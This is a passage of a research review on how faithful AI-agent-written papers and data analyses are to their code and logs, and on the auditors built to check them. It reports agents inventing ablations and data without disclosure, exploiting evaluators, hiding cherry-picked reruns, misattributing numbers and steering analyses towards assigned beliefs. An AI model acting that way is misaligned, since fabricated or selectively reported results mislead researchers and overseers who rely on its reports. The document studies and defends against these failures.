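Random guessing would score 50%, so the paper alone was almost no help. Adding the logs and code raised the overall F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of reported faults that were real, from 0.48 to 0.75. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated papers.

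The test design partly explains the poor result for papers alone. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own output, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe editing the code and logs, which may have left nothing in the paper for an auditor to find.

Even with logs and code, the auditor was not accurate enough to justify rejecting papers automatically. It found 78% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a particular fault, the auditor would correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 others, so only 22% of its flags would be right. A newer model or a corrected prompt might do better. The published prompt for selection on test results ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently because of a copying error.

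### Ablations that nobody ran

A reviewer's comments can cause a false claim. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and its code and tries to improve the method. Claude Sonnet 4, running in Claude Code, wrote the code and the new paper. An automated reviewer then commented on the draft, and the writing agent revised it.

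Ablation studies remove part of a method to see what it contributes. When the reviewer asked for more of them after the experiments were over, the agent often invented them. The review score went up because the reviewer read only the paper and could not compare it with the results. Miyai and colleagues warn that a text-only reviewer would miss the problem even if every ablation in a paper were invented.

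They tried an explicit instruction not to invent data or results, and a structured summary of every experiment and its outcome, which they found particularly important. Invention became less common but did not stop. They checked three finished papers against the code and results, and found that two described additional experiments that were never run. These claims were in the ablations and analysis, where human readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results.

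The third paper described a processing step that was optional in the code and that the experiments had not used. A checker with only the code could easily have accepted that description, but the record of what ran would have revealed the mismatch.

Drafts with higher review scores were not always more faithful. For one of the three starting papers, drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.50 out of 10 contained more false numbers and claims than the draft the researchers selected, which scored 6.

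During development, they also saw results that a paper could have reported faithfully and still been wrong. One task was to distinguish images of known classes from images of unknown ones. The test code processed the two kinds in separate batches, and the agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each score using its batch's average. That average carried information about the answer, so performance appeared to improve. Even with an accurate description of the method, a reader would have needed to know how the batches were formed to see why the gain was false.

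### Newer models and the question of intent

Miyai and colleagues point out that the four fault experiments used early systems without modern coding agents. The closest repetition on newer models is *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), which gave seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a simple set of tools and 33 research scenarios. Two scenarios reuse the 20 coded datasets and the 70% ceiling.

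The researchers found misconduct in one of 21 runs across the three scenarios on benchmark choice, and in none of the 21 runs on test leakage. The leakage result is encouraging, but the result on benchmark choice is weaker evidence because each model attempted each scenario only once, and a habit such as taking the first four items would not show up in one run. The researchers did not repeat the swap test.

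Undisclosed data substitution persisted. In three scenarios, the data file was empty or had large gaps, so the correct response was to say that the analysis was impossible. One file contained column headings but no data, yet Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, gave vibration and temperature statistics for machines that did not exist, and recommended a maintenance schedule.

The prompt for these runs forbade the agent to stop because of missing data. Yang, Liu and Xu removed that instruction and compared the results over 63 runs in each condition:

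| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Did so without disclosing it | 20.6% | 3.2% |

(They also write that every model invented data in all three scenarios, which is inconsistent with these figures.) The instruction hardly changed how often the models made up data, but it greatly changed how often they admitted it. Someone who deploys such an agent can therefore make its reports less honest without asking it to lie.

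A report that presents invented readings as measurements is dishonest in effect, whatever produced it, but a log that proves the substitution may not show whether the system intended to mislead. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of kernel at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs were complete, using a list of expected runs built from the same script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A claim of completeness based on that check would be false, but a programming mistake is enough to explain it.

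Lee and colleagues had nine agents write 135 papers on open research problems. An automated judge with access to the files found that agents had used held-out data during development for 23 of them. The researchers also inspected 64 runs by hand and found 21 in which the agent had reduced the required work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments. Alfaqeeh and colleagues later examined a sample of numbers from these papers. Of the 53 numbers that lacked proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. This pattern fits careless reporting better than invention.

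A case study called InnovationEval, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, provides stronger evidence of awareness. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Once the researcher removed the selection that went beyond the task, little of the claimed improvement remained. The transcripts show that the agents knew what they were doing, which makes an oversight unlikely but does not establish that they aimed to deceive anyone.

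The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Researchers read the language-model calls and all the submitted code behind two agent-written papers and found no significant attempt to win a high score with an unsupported result. Some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early was similar to gaming the task.

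## Audits that compare AI-written papers with their code and results

Luo and colleagues found that an automated auditor did little better than chance when given only a paper, and much better when also given the logs and code. Several 2026 audits start from those files. Their published error rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each audit counts as an error.

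### What counts as an error

The Chain-of-Evidence audit, introduced in *ScientistOne*, includes checks of whether a paper's main score can be reproduced and whether its method section matches the code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues judge each number separately. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) look for "claim drift", where a system still presents a claim as supported despite an unresolved mismatch with the source, code or experiment behind it.

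| Audit | What it judges | What counts as an error | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Evidence, scores | A paper's main score | Rerunning the code gives a different score | Counts as an error |
| Chain-of-Evidence, methods | A paper's method section | The code implements a fundamentally different algorithm | Does not arise, since every run left code |
| Misattribution study | One reported number | The files contain the value only for something else | Gets a separate label, "not found" |
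| Claim drift | One core claim and one kind of support | The claim conflicts with its source, code or experiments | Counts towards the published rate |

Two of these audits cover The AI Scientist v2. In the Chain-of-Evidence audit, 10 of the system's 15 method sections (67%) did not match the code. Wang and colleagues' audit covered 43 claims about the system's implementation. It confirmed a mismatch in 2 of them (5%) and could not settle another 29, so the rate would be 72% if all the unsettled claims were also mismatches. Neither rate is comparable with the 67%, because the two audits used different research tasks.

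### Rerunning the code

For the Chain-of-Evidence audit, five systems each wrote three papers on each of five computer-systems problems, such as sending data between cloud regions cheaply. That makes 75 papers, all based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each problem comes with an evaluator, a program that scores a solution, so an auditor can rerun the submitted code and see what it really achieves. There are four checks:

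- **Scores.** A language model extracts the main score from the paper, and software compares it with the average of five reruns. The permitted gap is 1%, or three standard deviations of the reruns as a share of their average if that is larger.
- **Task rules.** Five language-model judges read the code and vote on whether it breaks the rules, for example by hardcoding answers to known test cases.
- **References.** Software looks up every bibliography entry in scholarly databases, and a language model helps with near-misses.
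- **Methods.** Language-model judges read the method section beside the code and vote. Leaving out details is acceptable.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12/12 | 0/15 | 0/337 | 14/15 |
| DeepScientist | 11/12 | 0/15 | 42/201 | 5/15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9/12 | 1/15 | 21/222 | 12/15 |
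| The AI Scientist v2 | 5/12 | 10/15 | 0/159 | 5/15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5/12 | 0/15 | 3/196 | 3/15 |

The score column covers 12 papers per system because one task's score depends on the speed of the hardware.

A score can fail this check without being invented. In four of The AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the writing model had taken the score from a different experiment than the one whose code it submitted. One selected program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation. In another of the four, the reported score was worse than the correct one. Two more failures came from programs that tuned themselves only when a certain environment variable was unset. The rerun had set it, and one program scored 22.34 instead of the reported 26.26, which came from a real run but is hard to reproduce.

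A paper can also misdescribe what a number means. One DeepScientist paper on the cloud task, where the score is a cost and lower is better, relabelled the cost as "utility" and claimed that higher was better. Its figure of 1035.1 therefore appears to be the best result when it is the worst. A human expert's solution cost 626.24, about 40% less. The paper's figure also differed from the rerun by 26.7%. Comparing the numbers can detect that discrepancy, but would not have caught the reversed conclusion if the cost had reproduced exactly.

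An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1. The system had computed a measure of its own and presented it as the benchmark's score. Within the paper everything was consistent, including a comparison method at 1,537,927.99, so a reviewer with only the text would have had little reason to object. (The claimed improvement was also only 0.005%.)

AutoResearchClaw did worst on methods because the agent that writes the paper is given information about the experiments but not the program's logic, so it makes up algorithm names and descriptions. One paper's score was within about 3% of the rerun's, but the paper described a quick approximate cost model that the code did not contain. The code ran the full simulator at every step.

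### How far to trust the ranking

The Google researchers who built ScientistOne also designed the audit, chose the tasks and adapted the rival systems to them. They warn that The AI Scientist v2's results on task rules and methods are not a fair comparison, because its built-in research stages were poorly suited to these tasks and pushed it towards code that the judges flagged. The samples are also small. With 12 successes out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to about 74%, so ScientistOne's lead over DeepScientist's 11 out of 12 could easily be due to chance. The gap in invented references, 0 of 337 against 42 of 201, is much less likely to be.

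Two of the checks rely on votes by language models, so papers with the same exploit can get different verdicts. In a task on arranging tables, three systems independently found the same exploit. Their code rearranged the columns in a way that inflated the score, and the evaluator did not check whether values were still in the right columns. A paper counts as breaking the rules if at least three of five judges flag it. AI-Researcher's paper reached that threshold, DeepScientist's got two votes, and ScientistOne's got one. ScientistOne's 0/15 therefore includes a paper with the exploit that gave AI-Researcher its only violation.

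Human reviewers confirmed every failure flagged by the first three checks, but only a sample of the method judgements. Nobody searched systematically for failures the checks missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

### Tagging claims while writing

ScientistOne records the evidence for each claim before it writes the paper, to prevent these errors. A language model first drafts an outline and tags every factual claim with its source, such as a log line, a score file or a citation. Ordinary code checks that the sources exist and that the main score matches the best run. A second call to the language model looks for contradictions and overclaims, and a third softens or drops any claims that failed these checks. The system repeats this for up to two rounds and abandons the run if too few claims have support. Otherwise, it writes the paper from the outline, one section at a time.

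Turning an outline into prose can introduce new errors, so a component called the Claim Verifier goes through the finished draft. It compares each number with its tagged source, asks a language model whether the abstract of a cited work supports the claim, and compares the wording of method claims with the log. The system rewrites or removes the claims that fail, then strips out the tags. (data-to-paper, by contrast, leaves its number links in place for the reader.)

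Across ScientistOne's 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", which the software compared with an unrelated log line.

The 98.1% figure is less reassuring than it looks because a number passes if it is within 5% of the source. In the retailer example, the report gave 93.4% where the selected model's figure was 91.8%. The relative difference is 1.7%, so the wrong figure would pass even if its tag pointed to the correct line. The Claim Verifier also searches up to three lines either side of the tagged line, where a log might well list another model's result. The agent that develops the solution also maintains the log, so the 98.1% measures agreement with the agent's own notes. The audit's rerun is better evidence for the main score.

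False claims about methods can also reach the finished paper. The one ScientistOne paper that failed the methods check described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. The Claim Verifier also has trouble with vague praise such as "near-optimal", which contains no number to compare.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

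Alfaqeeh and colleagues count a number as misattributed if the agent's files contain it only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic. Their sample had 256 numbers from 18 papers written for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. The files supported 158 of these numbers, and 45 were settings or extraction errors. The remaining 53 are the unsupported numbers mentioned earlier, of which 47 were misattributed.

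The sample deliberately included many numbers that software had already traced, so unsupported numbers are underrepresented. After correction for this, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed. The six numbers the labellers could not find may not be invented either, since an agent can compute a value without saving it or quote it from earlier research.

| Number | What the paper called it | What it was in the files |
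|---|---|---|
| 0.9992 | Fidelity of the proposed method | Fidelity of the baseline |
| 0.045 | Error of the proposed method | A standard deviation from another ablation run |
| 0.144 | Error of a control that used raw inputs | Error of a version with a learned encoder |
| 1.57 | Increase in the number of quantum operations | Seconds taken by one step |

A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept all four. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because an agent's files hold thousands of values and short decimals recur by chance. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, and the one with the best-fitting label was a configuration setting.

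Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares words. For each matching entry, it takes the set C of content words around the number in the paper and the set E of words in the entry's label and file path, and calculates

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose a sentence has eight content words and an entry's label has four. If they share three words, they contain nine different words in total, and the score is 3 / (√9 × √8), or 0.35. If they share only one, the score is 1 / (√11 × √8), or 0.11, just below the checker's threshold of 0.12. In a real example, a sentence gave "half-chain entropy" as 0.8749, the files had 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, and the score was 0.38.

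A claim can still score high by chance in a file full of similar results, so the checker also scores ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different number, such as 0.4581 or 0.4585 in place of 0.4583. The original claim has to score higher than every decoy. This step reduces the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The labellers agreed with 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. However, the checker certifies only about a third of the numbers that the files support. In the held-out sample, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify were supported. A failure is therefore a reason for someone to check the number, but very weak evidence that the number is wrong.

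The method can also fail when a sentence omits the words that distinguish one result from another. The retailer's report gave a percentage of variation explained without naming a model. If model B's entry were labelled "variation explained, model B", it would share most of its words with that sentence, and the checker could certify the wrong percentage.

A language model (Claude Opus 5.5) given the same evidence as the labellers recognised about 95% of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among claims not used to tune any method, 52 numbers passed both the checker and the language model, and 51 of those were right. It seems sensible to use the checker first and then the language model to sort the remainder for human review.

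Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's papers. It certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. These percentages are lower bounds, and the study excluded some of the largest runs. The benchmark's own judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge applies two or three criteria on numbers to each paper, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it checks a few headline figures that Opus 5.5 gets right.

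### Mismatches and missing records

To check a claim, Wang and colleagues examine whether the cited source contains what the claim attributes to it, whether the code that ran implements the described design, and whether the experiments support the conclusion as worded. In one run of The AI Scientist v2, the system proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for that model. The claim has drifted if the paper credits the result to the addition, but not if the system updates the description to match the code.

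The published rate for each link is

(confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) / all claims that need that link

Wang and colleagues built XCIENTIST, a research system that keeps source passages, design changes and experiment records connected, and compared it with three other systems on three tasks. XCIENTIST had a lower rate than the other systems in all nine combinations of task and link. Its rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, while the other systems' rates ranged from 10.0% to 100%.

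Adding up the published counts shows where the advantage comes from. Claims that need more than one link appear more than once in these totals.

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Confirmed after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) |
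| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) |

XCIENTIST and EvoScientist differed little in confirmed mismatches. They differed much more in claims that the audit could not settle within its fixed budget. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the main advantage as better records.

For the last column, GPT-6 Astra reassessed the 198 unverifiable cases with web access and a broader search for evidence. Most were supported, but 35 were mismatches, 34 of them from the other three systems. Treating all the unverifiable claims as harmless would have hidden most of the real mismatches.

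Human reviewers then checked 20 selected cases and changed six of the automated labels, all to "supported". In five of the six, they had found records that the automated audit lacked. This suggests that the automated labels tend to be too harsh, but 20 selected cases are not enough to estimate how often. As with ScientistOne, the team that built the best-scoring system also designed the audit. The audit also judged each system on its own claims, and cautious claims are easier to support.

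### How often the auditors are wrong

Most of these audits use a language model, so their results depend partly on which one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers that GPT-6 Astra had graded for the benchmark. Each judge was very consistent when it repeated its own grading, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers on integrity while GPT-6 Astra passed 6, and nobody established which was right. The judges also ran in different software, so the choice of model may not be the only cause of the difference.

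Measuring an auditor's errors requires material whose faults are already known. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) ran a series of tests on such material and preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, came from a different company than the model that wrote the code. An item counted as flagged if the auditor found a fault serious enough to block it in any of several independent readings.

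| Material | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short general-purpose programs | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, prompt gives the whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, prompt names the single step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Reports with a consistently false result | 4 | 92% | 16% |
| Data tables | 4 | 46.4% | 2.9% |

The two rows on scientific code cover the same programs, each of which solved one step of a larger research problem. When the prompt opened with the whole problem, the auditor sometimes objected that the code did not solve all of it. Rewording the prompt around the single step nearly halved the false alarms, but the auditor also found fewer faults. An auditor's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false alarm rate and its instructions.

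More readings also increase the shares of both faulty and sound programs that are flagged. With the reworded prompt, one reading flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 programs of which 100 are faulty, one reading would on average flag 62 faulty and 178 sound programs. Eight readings would flag 73 faulty and 324 sound programs, which is 11 more faults found and 146 more false alarms.

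"Faulty" and "sound" here mean failing or passing the benchmark's tests, but Dong cites an expert audit that found some of those tests reject correct solutions. The low detection rate on general-purpose code is also hard to interpret. Three families of auditor all missed the same 57 faulty programs, and two language models judged that the written specifications for 44 of them did not specify the behaviour needed to pass the hidden tests.

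The test on reported results is closest to this report's subject. Each item contained a program, a run log, a results file and a short written report. In 49 items, Dong introduced an inconsistency between these files. In another 25, the log, the results file and the report all contained the same false value, such as 1000 when the program's output was 1.

A rule-based check that traced each number to its source caught all 49 inconsistencies but none of the 25 consistent falsehoods, which it could not detect because every file agreed. The language-model auditor flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, though its calculation was wrong in two cases. The programs were small, and this approach may not work for an experiment that takes hours to run. Rerunning the program is the more general remedy, but it missed four faults, all in results so close to zero that the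 error fell within the permitted tolerance.

The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 items that were supposed to be sound. Dong read all 12 and found previously missed mistakes in 8 of them, such as a wrong unit. The false alarm rate was therefore nearer 5% than 16%.

Of 140 faulty data tables, rules based on the documentation caught 92, the language model caught 65, and the two together caught 112. The language model did well on faults that required relating several columns. For example, it flagged one table because three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. But it caught none of the tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled target column, faults that can be detected only by comparing many rows.

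*Beyond the Text* (2026) audits whole papers with ReAgent, which searches the repository for code related to each claim and also runs that code.

### Write-ups that overstate without stating anything false

All of these audits start from a claim and look for its support, so they are poorly suited to finding what a paper leaves out. A clear example is InnovationEval, a study that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique, then compared the results with SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen.

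Both agents struggled, and both knowingly kept the best of many nearly identical training runs, which made random variation look like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up did not mention them at all.

Without the reruns, Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed down training. A checker could trace every reported score to the right run in the files and still miss the problem. Finding it requires counting the training runs and asking why there were so many.

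The write-ups also overstated how new the techniques were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that this was not directly untrue. In a later run, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, although the transcript shows that the model had searched the starting code for that name.

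## Data analysis agents that can try many analyses and report one

The InnovationEval write-ups hid how many training runs the agents had tried, though few of their statements were directly untrue. An agent that analyses data can mislead readers about a p-value in the same way. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the effects exists, the chance that at least one test comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent reports only that test, every sentence about it can be faithful to the log, with the correct variables, sample size and p-value. Readers will still take the result as evidence of an effect, although a search like this finds something significant more often than not even when no effect exists.

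Correcting for the number of tests in the log fails when the choice of analysis depended on the data but the log contains only one test.

### How a single test can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researchers can have a multiple comparisons problem even if they perform only one analysis. A p-value depends on what the whole procedure would produce in repeated samples. If researchers choose a test after looking at the data, that choice is part of the procedure.

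Suppose a rise in the minimum wage had no effect on employment among teenagers or adults, and an agent looks for an effect in either group. It compares the averages, sees a larger change among teenagers relative to the noise, and tests only teenagers. It would have tested adults if their change had been larger by the same measure, so its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, instead of 5%. With twenty groups the rate would be 64%, the same as if the agent had run all twenty tests.

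An agent's choice of analysis can depend on the sample even when the agent isn't looking for a significant result. Rubin (2017) gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if it makes the scale less reliable in the current sample. In a sample where the question didn't have this effect, the researcher would have kept it and run a different analysis. Gelman returned to the subject in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018).

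A report can truthfully say that the agent ran one test and still give a misleading p-value, if the agent chose that test after seeing the data. CONFIRM avoids this problem by locking its plan before it reads any outcome data, but most data analysis agents start by looking at the data.

### Many agents, one dataset

To see how much analytic choices matter, researchers have given many human teams the same data. In one well-known case, 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence that football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a similar study with AI agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They used the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers and a series of US election surveys, and told every agent which quantity to estimate. The agents ran on four language models (two from the Claude 4.5 family and two from Qwen3) under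 five prompts. One prompt called the hypothesis implausible, one described it neutrally and one called it plausible. The other two asked the agent to find support for it, and one of these openly encouraged a search for significance.

An AI auditor read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 67%. Even among the runs that passed, estimates from the election surveys ranged from negative to positive. On the election surveys, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the most encouraging prompt than under the most sceptical one. On the programming trial, the difference was 66 points. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference.

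The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three mild prompts, but 53% and 57% under the two that asked for support. These rejections narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them. But the auditor had the transcripts, which readers of a published report usually lack.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested what reviewers can detect without them. They chose four disputed questions:

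- Does immigration affect support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health?
- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index?

For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating an opposing one. All were Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 models to report.

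On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the assigned beliefs. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained, which could only have come from the agents' choices.

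According to the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. Their estimates then moved apart as they chose different models to try, and the final selection widened the gap. In one example, two agents got almost identical negative estimates from a simple regression and responded in different ways, either of which a statistician could defend. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded a consistent negative effect, while the agent with the opposite belief suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and planned to adjust for them.

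GPT-5.4 reviewed a summary of each final analysis for major methodological errors and passed 137 of 160 (86%). Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field examined 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). Neither review could have detected selective reporting, because each summary described one model and omitted the other 99. Reviewers could judge whether the reported analysis was reasonable, but not why the agent chose it.

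The study required every agent to fit 100 models and pick one, so it shows how a belief affects an agent's search but not how often agents search unprompted. The effect of beliefs also seems weaker in newer models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with the anti-immigration belief found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with the opposite belief found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

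### Verdicts that change without the estimates

An agent's verdict can change even when its estimates do not. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5). The hypothesis was that immigration reduces support for social policy, so significant negative estimates support it. In each run the agent wrote a plan, fitted its models and wrote a conclusion, and the researchers recorded whether it declared the hypothesis supported. A second set of runs used a confirmatory prompt, which told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis".

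| Agent and prompt | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs declaring support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little between the two conditions, and the confidence intervals overlap, but the share of its verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. The results were compatible with either verdict. Under the neutral prompt, an average run fitted 53 models, so roughly ten of its estimates would have been significantly negative and most of the rest not significant. The agent could cite the ten or emphasize the others in its conclusion, and every number it gave would match the results file.

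Alizadeh and colleagues separate the choice of methods from the verdict, the step that turns estimates into an answer, because the two prompts led to nearly the same estimates but opposite conclusions. A checker who compared only the estimates would miss this change, and one who read only the conclusions would think that the evidence had reversed. Catching the problem requires examining the rule that connects the estimates to the verdict.

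Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated a rule, such as declaring support if at least four of six outcomes had significant negative estimates. Under the confirmatory prompt, 8 plans stated one, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support.

Their counts also suggest that missing rules are not the whole explanation. At most 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must also have declared support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. Some of the later rules were probably easier to satisfy, since the number of plans requiring a minimum number of significant outcomes fell from six to two. One run introduced a rule after seeing the results, which was to count estimates in the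 expected direction.

A rule written in advance and applied by code would make the verdict checkable. Asking the agent to write its own rule gives less protection, because the same prompt can influence the rule.

The result comes from one research question, and only one of the two agents showed a large change. Selection was also part of the prompt, so Claude Code was following instructions. When Alizadeh and colleagues instead told the agents that they believed the hypothesis, the estimates did not shift, and the small rise in supportive verdicts could have been due to chance.

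### Rerunning the agent to correct its p-value

Current agents still select results when someone asks for an interesting one. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

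The chosen tests were valid in themselves. When the researchers took programs that Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on new data with no effects, the programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as they should. The false findings came from using the same data both to choose the analysis and to test it.

Nobody can list every analysis an agent might have chosen, but an agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again from the same prompt with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how strongly its choice depends on the result:

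1. Run the agent once on the full data, and save its code and its p-value, u.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each. Put a subsample in the "favourable" group if its p-value is u or lower, and in the "unfavourable" group otherwise.
3. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt. Record how often the copies choose the original analysis.

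If the copies choose it on a share a₁ of favourable subsamples and a₀ of unfavourable ones, the corrected p-value is

p = u a₁ / (u a₁ + (1 − u) a₀)

When there is no effect, a valid p-value is u or lower in a share u of all datasets. The numerator is therefore the share of datasets where the p-value is that low and the agent chooses this analysis, and the denominator is the share where the agent chooses it, whatever the p-value. Their ratio is the chance of a p-value this low among the datasets where the agent would have reported this analysis. If the agent's choice does not depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays at u.

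The copies need realistic data. Ordinary bootstrap samples contain duplicate rows, which an agent might detect, so the researchers sample without replacement. They also update the sample size in the data's documentation, because agents in early experiments detected a mismatch between the documentation and the data and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile them.

The researchers tested the correction with Luna on simulated trials and on data from three published studies, where they had shuffled the treatment or added a fake one so that there was no effect to find. They counted a corrected result as significant only if the upper confidence bound on the corrected p-value, which allows for the limited number of reruns, was below 0.05.

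| Data | Agent's p-value significant | Significant after correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Real studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100.0% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100.0% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false findings, but the corrected analyses also missed some real effects. They detected the smaller effect half the time, compared with almost four fifths of the time for a researcher who knew in advance which outcome to test. The difference arose partly because the agent sometimes chose an outcome that the programme had not affected.

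### The minimum-wage example

In 1994, Card and Krueger compared the change in employment at fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the data from 410 restaurants and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify.

Luna reported that the increase raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). It counted full-time-equivalent staff, excluding managers, and adjusted for restaurant chain. Card and Krueger had found a gain of 2.30 (p = 0.055) in a similar regression that included managers.

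The researchers then reran Luna on about 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants. It chose the original analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). The formula gives

p = 0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.0719) = 0.043

The corrected p-value is 1.72 times the original. It is still below 0.05, but its upper confidence bound is 0.052, so the finding is no longer significant by the researchers' rule. The 2.97 and the 0.025 were both faithful to the output of Luna's code.

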